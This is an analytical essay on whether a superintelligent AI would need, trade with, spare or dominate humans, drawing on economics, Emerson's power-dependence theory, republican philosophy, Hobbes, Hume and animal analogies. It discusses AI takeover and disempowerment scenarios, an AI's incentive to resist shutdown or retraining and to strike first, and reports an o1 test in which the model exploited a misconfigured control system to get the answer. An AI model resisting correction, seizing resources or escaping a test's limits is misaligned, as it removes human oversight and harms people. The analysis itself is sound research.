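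*Discussion*, a published response by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), questions whether workers would be sure to gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today would be starting from partial automation, and wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could also limit growth. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they might not pay people what their work was worth. But Thompson and colleagues also think the change could be slow, because a task can be possible to automate long before it is worth automating. They cite a 2024 estimate that employing people for many computer vision tasks would make sense for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

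In Restrepo's model, wages can change gradually or suddenly. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, each worker's wages change smoothly and total wages rise. If the limit is instead knowledge of how to automate a task, wages can jump or drop. Workers who do one of the last essential tasks left to humans may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as machines can do that task.

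*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, has a similar turning point. In Smith's summary of their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but human labour remains a valuable complement to machines until the last task is automated. It then abruptly becomes a poor substitute for them, and wages collapse, though not to zero. Wages grow without limit only in scenarios where some tasks still require humans. Scarce energy and land can push wages down in the long run, and innovation can push them up.

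*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives physical tasks a different automation cost from cognitive ones. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving about and handling objects is often harder for machines than reasoning. If people keep some essential physical work, labour can keep a positive share of income even as computing power grows without limit. That would protect workers only until machines could do the physical work cheaply, and Restrepo assumes that they eventually can.

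*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Wages fall if AI labour is a strong substitute for human labour, but the gains can spread widely if it complements human labour. As AI capital accumulates, the value of an additional hour of human work may approach zero. This is bleaker than Restrepo's result, in which every hour of human work still saves some computing power.

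These results depend on assumptions about what machines can do and how easily they can replace people. Nobody can yet measure either for a superintelligence, so the results are not forecasts. Restrepo's model is the most relevant to an AI that can do everything, and in it, people rely on modest wages and on property.

### The sunlight argument

People sometimes argue that a superintelligence would leave humans' property alone because it is such a small part of the Solar System. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to answer them. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. If the AI left a hole for Earth, it would lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light.

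Yudkowsky compares asking the AI to leave the hole with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for money. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, but he won't send a stranger that much just because he can afford it. The hole would leave the AI with slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, so it would need some reason to want the hole.

Trade could give the AI a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, but Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a single biscuit for $77. Arnault would pay that only if he wanted the biscuit that much and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people on Earth would have to use their sunlight to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with that light itself. The theorem does not guarantee this, just as it did not in the worked example.

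Yudkowsky says that he is refuting only one claim, that superintelligences will spare humans because the Solar System is large. He succeeds, because a small cost is still a cost to an AI that cares nothing for the people it would be sparing. His argument doesn't show that the AI would care nothing. If it cared even slightly, the low price would matter a great deal, which is why Christiano's argument about slight kindness survives it. Yudkowsky replies that an AI that cared wouldn't need a large Solar System anyway. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing their food with sunlight would take far more.)

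The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's main reason is that a company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. For example, OpenAI's model o1 attempted a hacking test whose target had failed to start. It found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer.

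This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but a persistent system may still have a task that ends. Yudkowsky gives two more arguments that an AI would always want more resources. An AI with many different goals would probably have at least one that it could always further with a little more energy, and even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy. Both are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely either is.

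An AI would also have to become extremely advanced before it faced this choice. While it was confined to Earth, it couldn't collect the rest of the Sun's light, and human land and power stations would make up a large part of the resources it could reach. Sparing them would mean giving up much more than half a billionth of its resources. But at that stage people might still be able to resist, or might offer work that the AI couldn't yet do without them.

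### Whether legal rights could make trade safer than conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to make trade more attractive than attack. They think AIs with their own goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. At present, an AI company may shut down or retrain a system with the wrong goals, so the system would have reason to resist and people would have reason to act first.

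Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does.

| AI's choice | Humans' choice | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | Ignore | 5,000 | 0 |
| Ignore | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | Ignore | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Courts can enforce small contracts between humans and an AI, but not a treaty against attacking, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing power, and then make another such deal. In the model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, and the exchanges can continue indefinitely as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would have brought.

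This makes peace more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If one side expects the other to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The parties also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, too little to sustain peace. In their model, peace can last only if the discount is at most 0.06% per exchange. That limit is about 20% a year if the parties trade daily, which is easy to meet, but only 0.06% a year if they trade annually, which would take enormous patience.

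The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to lose their absolute advantages eventually, after which the argument relies on comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If a shortage of chips limited it, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip to find primes. It would never run out of primes to look for, so this could go on however intelligent it became. This is like the worked example if the AI had no use for the human's energy. It would gain from the human's work and lose nothing by letting the human live.

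Salib and Goldstein accept that the scheme fails if the AI is limited mainly by a shortage of energy. The AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". In the AXRP interview, Salib also agrees that wages could fall below what people need to live, and that the trouble of dealing with humans could prevent trades that would otherwise benefit both sides.

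Filan asks Salib what happens when the gap in power becomes very large. If both sides expect AIs to become strong enough to take everything, humans would have reason to strike before that happens, and AIs would have reason to strike before humans do. Salib replies that greater capability doesn't by itself end trade. The outcome depends on whether killing people is worth more to the AI than paying them to work, which is hard to judge in advance. But he accepts that both sides have to believe profitable trade might continue indefinitely.

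Salib is right that a gap in ability doesn't make trade worthless, but a large gap in power weakens the other conditions the scheme depends on. The model gives both sides the same payoffs, so the AI has as much to lose from a war as humans do. A superintelligence certain of an easy win would have little to lose, and it would obey a court only for as long as it chose to. The model also treats the spoils of an attack as a single prize of 5,000, while the gains from trade accumulate. Captured land and energy would keep producing too. In the worked example, the AI would be comparing 2 A a day from trade with 10 A a day from the human's energy, and repeating the trade would never make up the difference.

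Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support their general point about incentives. But the people on both sides had similar abilities and needs, and neither side could quickly copy its own workers, as a superintelligent AI might.

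Humans could try to make an attack less worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. This would work only against an AI that couldn't disable the system first, so it too becomes less reliable as the gap in power grows.

Their proposal therefore makes most sense for AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and still depend on humans for chips and labour. Salib hopes to use the period when such AIs exist to influence what comes later. For instance, humans could grant the first such AIs rights on condition that they followed rules to slow further AI progress. An AI might accept if it preferred a secure share of the world to a war it could lose. A superintelligence that expected to win such a war would have much less reason to agree.

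## Whether unequal power alone makes the weaker side dependent

Trade, courts and deterrence all protect people less reliably as the gap in power grows. Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that the gap by itself would make humans dependent on a superintelligence, whatever it wanted and whatever they had to sell. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence could greatly affect humans' situation, and humans could do little to affect its situation.
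2. A party that can do this controls things that the weaker side wants and cannot get elsewhere.
3. Anyone who wants what another party controls, and cannot get it elsewhere, depends on that party.
4. Therefore, humans would depend on the superintelligence.

Premise 3 only defines dependence, and premise 1 assumes that intelligence brings power, which needs its own evidence. Saying that unequal power "alone" creates dependence leaves premise 2 unstated. A man with a bulldozer could flatten his neighbour's house, but he doesn't provide her housing. He controls only whether the house stays standing. Premise 2 is true if the things she wants include his leaving the house standing, but false if it means that the stronger side must be supplying the weaker side with something.

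### Supply and forbearance

Sociologists have a theory that helps to separate these two meanings. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that B depends on A more the more B wants goals that A can help or hinder, and less the more easily B can reach those goals without A. A builder depends heavily on a bank if he badly wants to build a house and no other bank will lend to him. Emerson left the exact formula open, but he tied dependence to power with an equation:

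power of A over B = dependence of B on A

He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tried. Power in this sense is a property of a relationship, so calling someone powerful makes no sense without saying over whom.

In Emerson's sense, an AI's intelligence, factories and rockets give it power over people only when people want something it controls. The equation seems to make the argument true by definition, since humans would depend on any AI that had power over them, but an AI could have those capabilities without having that power.

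People wouldn't depend on the superintelligence that moves to the asteroid belt for anything they live on. But if they learned that it could cure cancer, they would want a cure that nobody else could supply, and would depend on it for that. Great ability can therefore create dependence by creating new wants, although people would be depending on it for something they had previously lived without.

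Suppose an AI runs the systems that supply people's food and electricity. People depend on it heavily, but mainly because they have no other way to run those systems. They would depend almost as much on mediocre software doing the same job. A region with seed stores, hand-operated valves and engineers who remembered the old procedures would depend less on the same AI.

Inequality can also grow without any increase in dependence. Suppose the AI needs human crews to maintain its power stations, as present systems do, and each side's dependence on the other is 9 out of 10. Emerson measures a power advantage by subtracting one side's power from the other's, so neither side has an advantage. If robots then replace the crews, the AI's dependence falls to 0 and its advantage rises to 9. People depend on the AI as much as before, but they have lost their power over it.

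Finally, suppose that people run their own farms and power stations, but an AI could destroy these at will. The AI supplies nothing, yet people will eat tomorrow only if it chooses not to act. Emerson's theory can cover this case. He describes each party as able to help or hinder what the other wants, and he says in a footnote that his idea of dependence covers most if not all of the forms of power listed by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, which include coercion. People would depend on the AI's restraint, just as the mechanic depends on the gunman who makes him repair the getaway car.

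The two kinds of dependence differ in what would happen if the AI vanished overnight. People who relied on it to run their food system would soon go hungry, while people whose food system it only had the power to destroy would be safer. Backup systems would protect the first group against losing their supplier, but would do little to protect the second from an AI that could destroy the backups too.

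If being exposed to harm from others counts as depending on them, almost everyone depends on many others. Pedestrians depend on drivers not to hit them, and cities depend on every state with nuclear missiles not to attack them. But drivers fear prison and collisions, and nuclear states fear retaliation. This kind of dependence is serious when the weaker side has no such protection. Power alone therefore makes humans dependent on an AI only if it can harm what they value and they can neither stop nor punish it. The argument's first premise assumes both conditions, but superior intelligence doesn't guarantee either of them.

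Emerson lists four ways to make an unequal relation more equal. The weaker side can want less, find alternatives, make the stronger side want more from it, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union. Most of these would fail against an AI that could destroy the food supply. People can't stop wanting to eat, and an AI that can build its own workers won't lack alternatives to humans. The remaining option is to make the AI want something from people, for example by training it to care about their welfare.

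The weaker side may also adapt by changing its values until the stronger side's demands no longer hurt, which Emerson calls cost reduction. This leaves the inequality as it was. A population that had done this might seem content, but that would be poor evidence that it had any control.

### Domination without interference

According to the republican tradition in political philosophy, people who live at another's mercy have lost their freedom, even if nothing bad ever happens to them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to superintelligence. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as ..."

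Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can choose it without having to consider the interests or opinions of those it affects. A kind master still dominates his slave, because he can interfere whenever he likes. A democratic government interferes with its citizens when it taxes them, but it need not dominate them, because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

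Sparrow argues that even if a friendly superintelligence listened to people's reasons, they would still need a way to check its power if its answers failed to persuade them. He expects that without one, people would try to please the machine, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about its reaction. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow thinks nobody could pass it with a superintelligence. He concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem and that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

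This is the best defence of the claim that power alone is enough, but it supports the claim that the weaker side lacks freedom, not that it relies on the stronger side for supplies. A household may depend on one company for all its water without being dominated by it, if courts and regulators can overrule the company. A self-sufficient people could be completely dominated by an AI and need nothing from it except restraint.

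Sparrow's argument is harder to apply to an AI that is reliably constrained. He says that a machine certain never to want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine that *could not* act against humanity's interests would leave people free, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that it would count as a genuine agent. He also warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

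The difference between these two machines is slight. If an AI's design guarantees that it will never want to harm anyone, it is hard to say what more would make it incapable of wanting to. Pettit's requirement that people can contest a decision is a better test of whether an AI has unchecked power over them. An AI that sincerely served human interests but accepted no correction would impose its mistakes on people. If it reliably stopped when people told it to, it would not have unchecked power over them, however much more intelligent it was. Sparrow's argument therefore applies to a superintelligence that people can't correct. Following the literature on superintelligence, he assumes that people couldn't correct any superintelligence.

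Even a perfectly obedient AI could leave most people dominated by whoever gives it orders. If only one company or government could direct or stop the AI, everyone else would be at the mercy of that company or government.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that human control could survive a very large gap in ability. Rost imagines a superintelligence that has a limited constitutional role and at least tries to do its job. Humans can override it and must periodically renew its role. The legal right to override it would be worth little if people could not use that right in practice.

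Rost compares this AI with a central bank, whose staff know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. The bank publishes its decisions, its leaders answer questions, and politicians can replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge how well the AI is doing.

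Rost also discusses Cincinnatus. The Romans made him dictator in 458 BC, and he dealt with a military crisis and resigned within sixteen days. He gave up power voluntarily, but the people around him expected him to and could have punished him for refusing. A superintelligence might not face any such pressure. Rost allows that it might accept correction for its own reasons, such as wanting to keep people's trust.

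Rost's conclusion follows partly from his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" once the overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for ordinary checks to work, so by definition those checks fail beyond that point. It doesn't follow that every superintelligence would be beyond it. People don't have to understand an AI's reasoning to use an off switch that it reliably obeys, although they would need some way to tell when to use it. Several AIs might also restrain one another, which Rost thinks could change the analysis. Nobody has yet shown how to make a superintelligence reliably correctable, so Sparrow's worry remains an unsolved problem of engineering and politics, though it isn't a necessary consequence of unequal ability.

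### Whether AI's gain must be humans' loss

Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that humans don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it, because there are two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do things, and *power-over* is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and therefore power-to, but the patients also gain power-to because they can do more with their lives. Nobody can have illegitimate power-over, however, unless someone else is subject to it.

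The argument from instrumental goals is about power-to, since it gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. It doesn't immediately follow that the AI will gain power over people. The dependence argument has the same gap, because it moves from what an AI can do to what it controls in people's lives.

Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. People lose control of their own actions under domination, by which he means illegitimate power over them. They lose the capacity to build good lives under incapacitation, because they can't get food, find shelter or form relationships. Humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation under disenfranchisement. One can happen without the others. If humans kept the Earth while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way, humans could go on living well and running their own affairs but would have no say in most of what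 happened.

Bales largely agrees with Sparrow that humans would live under potential domination if AI systems became capable and numerous enough and ran military and economic systems. He is more interested in whether the AI would use its power over people. Its main reasons would be to get work out of them and to stop them from threatening it. But an AI that is too weak can't control people, and a sufficiently powerful one gains little from their work and has little to fear from them. Both reasons therefore apply only in a "Goldilocks zone" between these extremes, and such a zone may not exist. Even inside it, hiring people might work better than forcing them to work, since force invites retaliation.

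This implies that a superintelligence that needed nothing from humans would have less reason to rule them. Humans still might not be safe, because it could take their land and energy without ruling them. Bales thinks this is likely only if its goals are very broad in scale and time.

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain substantial power and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing. If those goals are also very broad, he finds the case for radical disempowerment relatively strong, but he considers the evidence for the strongest assumptions speculative. His analysis shows that anyone who predicts humans will lose their power has to make some claim about the AI's goals and what it competes with people for, though it doesn't show that humans would keep their power.

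### Hobbes and Hume on rough equality

Long before anyone worried about AI, political philosophers asked what happens when one side is beyond the other's reach. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are by nature equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others in the same danger. Since nobody is strong enough to be safe, everyone has a reason to accept laws that protect everyone. People depend on one another's restraint, and because this dependence is mutual, it gives them a basis for agreement.

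Humans might be equal to an early superintelligence in this sense. People could cut the power or bomb the buildings if it ran in a few known data centres, but they could do much less if it had hidden copies and its own sources of energy. Hobbes's reason for peace would weaken as the AI became harder to hurt, even if humans were no worse off than before.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. The creatures would also have no property rights, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

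Hume's creatures have possessions of their own and don't depend on people for supplies, but they keep those possessions only as long as people allow it. Humans who run their own farms within reach of an AI that could destroy them are in the same situation. The same insecurity is a serious problem for the hope that people could live on income from property after machines take over most work.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that rational beings have rights however weak they are. They may be right about how an AI ought to behave, but their arguments would protect people only if the AI accepted them. Hume also thought that kindness could restrain the stronger side even where justice did not apply, so the weaker side in his example may be treated well, but it has no way to insist on it.

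Hume's own discussion includes an exception to the rule that weakness leaves people helpless. He wrote that men acting together had enough force to keep women in a kind of slavery, and in many nations did so, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion. His explanation is patronising, but he is right that a weaker side can benefit from divisions among the strong. Bales similarly suggests that humans might ally with some AI systems against others. This would be much harder if the AI systems were copies of one another with the same goals.

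### The mother and the infant

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, believes a weaker party can control a stronger one. At a conference in August 2025, he said that the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore proposed giving AI maternal instincts. He expects most such AIs would want to keep those instincts, because losing them would endanger the people they cared about.

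Infants are among the most dependent creatures, so they aren't a counterexample to the claim that greater power makes the weaker side dependent. They do show that a dependent party can still have influence. In Emerson's terms, a mother badly wants her baby to be well, so the baby controls something that matters to her and can't easily be replaced. Its crying can wake her night after night only because she cares.

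It is also misleading to say that a baby controls its mother. The baby can make her respond, but she chooses how, and a loving mother will take a screaming child for a vaccination. According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton contrasts an assistant, whom you can fire, with a mother, whom you can't. Sparrow objects to this inability to fire the one in charge. The arrangement is acceptable for infants partly because they grow up and partly because relatives, doctors and courts can step in if a mother neglects her child. Adults under a superintelligence would never outgrow it and might have nobody to appeal to. Hinton hopes that caring AIs would take on that protective role, and in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* he says that only they could protect people from rogue AIs.

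The TechCentral.ie article criticises the metaphor as sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but AI developers could pursue the same idea under the name of parental care. A greater difficulty is that no one knows how to build such care into a superintelligence, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* Another commenter offers housecats as a better precedent, since they have secured the care of a far more intelligent species, largely by exploiting its maternal instinct. The examples of mothers and housecats both support the view that care can protect the weak, but the weak still depend on that care.

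Less capable people sometimes direct more capable ones, as a baby does its mother. Legislators oversee central bankers who know far more about banking than they do, and patients can refuse an operation that their surgeon recommends. Legislators and patients rely on laws and alternatives instead of love. In both cases, though, the gap in ability is small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligent AI, and human institutions can enforce the rules against either side.

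### Dependence that people choose

People can also become dependent on machines by relying on them, long before the machines have any power of their own. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, drew attention to this possibility in his 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had gravely injured a friend of Joy's with a bomb. Joy condemned the violence but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

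Kaczynski argued that people could become dependent on machines without deliberately handing them power and without the machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He also described a future in which a small elite kept control of the machines. The elite would no longer need ordinary people's work, so whether ordinary people survived would depend on how kind the elite was.

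In the first of these futures, as in the gradual reliance that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, dependence comes before unequal power. The stronger side can then use its power to increase dependence further by removing people's alternatives, for example by buying up the land on which they could grow their own food, but it would also need a motive to do so.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers earn about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms have a reason to make what people want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over this work, people lose formal influence, such as votes and boycotts, as well as the less visible influence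 that comes from being necessary.

People could lose influence even if no AI sought power. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. Solving one problem may also make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford to eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, which people might suffer while growing richer, from an absolute loss, after which they might struggle to meet basic needs.

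Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it lives on income such as oil revenue. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for health care, schools and many government jobs. These two countries are better evidence that citizens lose their political voice when the state stops needing their taxes than that they lose their livelihoods. In Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, citizens have kept both their political voice and their livelihoods. Rentier states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they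 can't show what a state would do if it needed nobody.

People may start to lose influence before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If people in those teams let the AI's values shape the work and still outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values while humans were nominally doing it. The study rightly does not treat all deference to AI as harmful, since someone who follows sound advice may get more of what they want.

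Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive, describing feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but omitting feedback that could slow it. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and that the United States, China and the European Union are unlikely to adopt AI at the same speed or under the same rules.

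He is right that a smooth and uniform decline is unlikely. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and resistance alone doesn't answer the argument about need. Strikes work because an employer can't easily replace the strikers, and riots work when the authorities lack the force or the will to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both, by doing the strikers' work and by helping the state predict and suppress unrest. People would therefore be most likely to keep their influence if they resisted while firms and governments still needed them.

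## What the treatment of animals shows

Animals can't bargain by withholding their labor, and over the past two centuries people have found substitutes for much of what animals used to provide. Their treatment is therefore an obvious source of evidence about what happens to creatures that a more intelligent species can do without. Butler compared people living under machines to horses and dogs, while those who hold the no-need claim often compare a superintelligence to a person who doesn't eat meat.

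### Whether humans need to eat animals

The comparison with meat starts from the premise that humans can get every nutrient they need without eating animals. Humans therefore don't need animals for food, and they are much more intelligent than the animals they eat. A superintelligence might likewise get everything it wants without humans. This example shows that a more intelligent party can sometimes do without a less intelligent one, but not that it always will.

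The premise has good support for adults. *Vegetarian Dietary Patterns for Adults* (Raj, Guest and colleagues, 2025), a position paper of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the American professional body for dietitians, concludes that a well-planned vegan diet can be nutritionally adequate for adults who are not pregnant or breastfeeding. One large study it cites illustrates why planning matters. Vegan women who took vitamin D and calcium supplements had the same risk of hip fracture as women who ate meat, while those who took neither had almost three times the risk.

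Professional bodies disagree more about vegan diets for children than for adults. *Update of the DGE position on vegan diet* (Klug, Barbaresko et al., 2024), written for the German Nutrition Society, concludes that a vegan diet can be healthy for the general population if people take vitamin B12. It finds too little data to recommend the diet or advise against it for children, pregnant and breastfeeding women, and the elderly. *Vegan diet and nutritional status in infants, children and adolescents* (Verduci, Köglmeier et al., 2025) reviews ten studies covering about 1,500 vegan children. Their height and body mass index did not differ significantly from those of other children, but the review still finds the evidence inconclusive on whether a strict vegan diet supports normal growth. *Plant-Based Diets in Pediatric Subjects* reports that three Italian medical societies advise against vegan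 diets before the age of two.

The US government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, published in January 2026, recommend eating both animal and plant protein and list fifteen nutrients that vegans often get too little of. They advise vegans to fill the gaps with supplements and a varied diet. No known nutrient has to come from an animal, so the disagreement is about how reliably people manage without animal foods, particularly when feeding small children.

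Vitamin B12 is the hardest nutrient to get from plants, and animals don't make it either. Only bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, make it, as *What is the role of microbial biotechnology and genetic engineering in medicine?* explains. Manufacturers grow the bacteria in tanks and extract the vitamin. *Microbial and Genetic Resources for Cobalamin (Vitamin B12) Biosynthesis* reports that they produce more than 30 tonnes a year. At the recommended 2.5 micrograms a day, everyone alive would need only about 7 tonnes. Farmers add some of the rest to feed for pigs, poultry and calves, so a person who eats pork may be getting B12 from the same tanks as a vegan.

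This weakens the comparison as support for the no-need claim. Chemists can make B12 without bacteria, but the process takes about 70 reactions and is too expensive to be worthwhile, so people still need bacteria, which have no intelligence at all. People also rely on insects to pollinate many fruit and nut crops, on soil organisms to recycle nutrients, and on gut microbes to help regulate digestion and immunity. Humanity could survive without bees, because wheat, rice and maize don't need insects, but no one has an affordable substitute for bees.

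Intelligence alone did not free people from needing animal foods. People in 1900 were about as intelligent as people today, but chemists first isolated vitamin B12 in 1948. Before then, strict vegans risked a deficiency that no doctor could treat with a supplement. An AI might likewise still need humans long after becoming more intelligent than them.

Most people who could give up animal foods haven't done so. According to Raj and colleagues, only about 6% of American adults are vegetarian or vegan. The others keep eating meat out of taste, convenience or family habit. This example can be used to argue that an AI could do without humans, but it is also a case in which the stronger side keeps using the weaker one without needing to. An AI that didn't need people might still want to use them for something, possibly in ways they would dislike.

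### Animals that people need, use, like or ignore

Biologists often compare animal populations by biomass, their combined weight, because a count would treat a mouse and a whale alike. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives the following shares for mammals.

| Mammals | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Cattle | 38% |
| Humans | 36% |
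| Other livestock, including horses | 19% |
| Dogs | 2% |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 3% |
| Wild mammals on land | 2% |

Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works.

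The figures for wild mammals are uncertain, since global counts exist for only about 6% of land species. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for 158 species, more than twice the table's figure for all wild land mammals. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method implies implausibly large populations and that ten species account for about 85% of the total. Even if the critics were right, the 158 species would make up only about 5% of the weight of all mammals.

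Usefulness has clearly made some kinds of animal very numerous. Cattle outweigh humanity, and poultry probably weigh more than twice as much as all wild birds. But a kind can thrive while its members live badly. Farmers usually slaughter chickens bred for meat at about six weeks old, although a chicken can live for several years, and many of them spend those weeks in crowded sheds. When people want an animal's body, they have a reason to keep it alive only until it stops growing profitably. (Some farm animals do live well, and life in the wild is often short and painful, so the numbers alone can't show which animals are better off.)

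Animals can also stop being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page of the supplement to their book, that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s. By 1960, when tractors, lorries and cars had taken over most of their work, about 3 million remained. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the surviving horses were still useful for some farm work and for sport, or belonged to people who loved them. They think even fewer would have survived if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

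The comparison with horses is good evidence that past usefulness doesn't protect anyone once a cheaper substitute exists. It is weaker evidence of how humans would die out. A horse lives for about 25 years and horse numbers fell over about four decades, so owners could cause much of the decline by breeding fewer foals, though they also sent many horses to slaughter. Humans don't need an employer's permission to have children, so an AI that merely stopped hiring them wouldn't reduce their numbers this way, unless it also took their land and energy or wages fell below what they needed to live.

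Cattle may one day be in the same position as horses. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites research suggesting that growing meat from cells in tanks could free up to 99% of the land now used for meat production. If that meat also became cheaper and tastier than beef, ranchers would have little reason to keep breeding cattle, which now number more than a billion. The population would then fall once enough factories had been built.

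People's affection for animals lasts longer than their need for the animals' work. The American horse population has recovered to perhaps six or seven million, largely because people enjoy riding and keeping horses. Our World in Data reports an estimate of nearly a billion dogs, which it considers plausible but high, and calculates that dogs together weigh as much as all wild land mammals. Many of these dogs are strays, but those with devoted owners get food and medical care into old age.

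Owners also decide where their pets live, whether they breed and often when they die. Because buyers find flat faces appealing, breeders have given pugs faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. The owners in such cases do care, but about a version of the animal that suits them. Soares fears this kind of outcome when he suggests that an AI might care about people and remake them into something it liked better.

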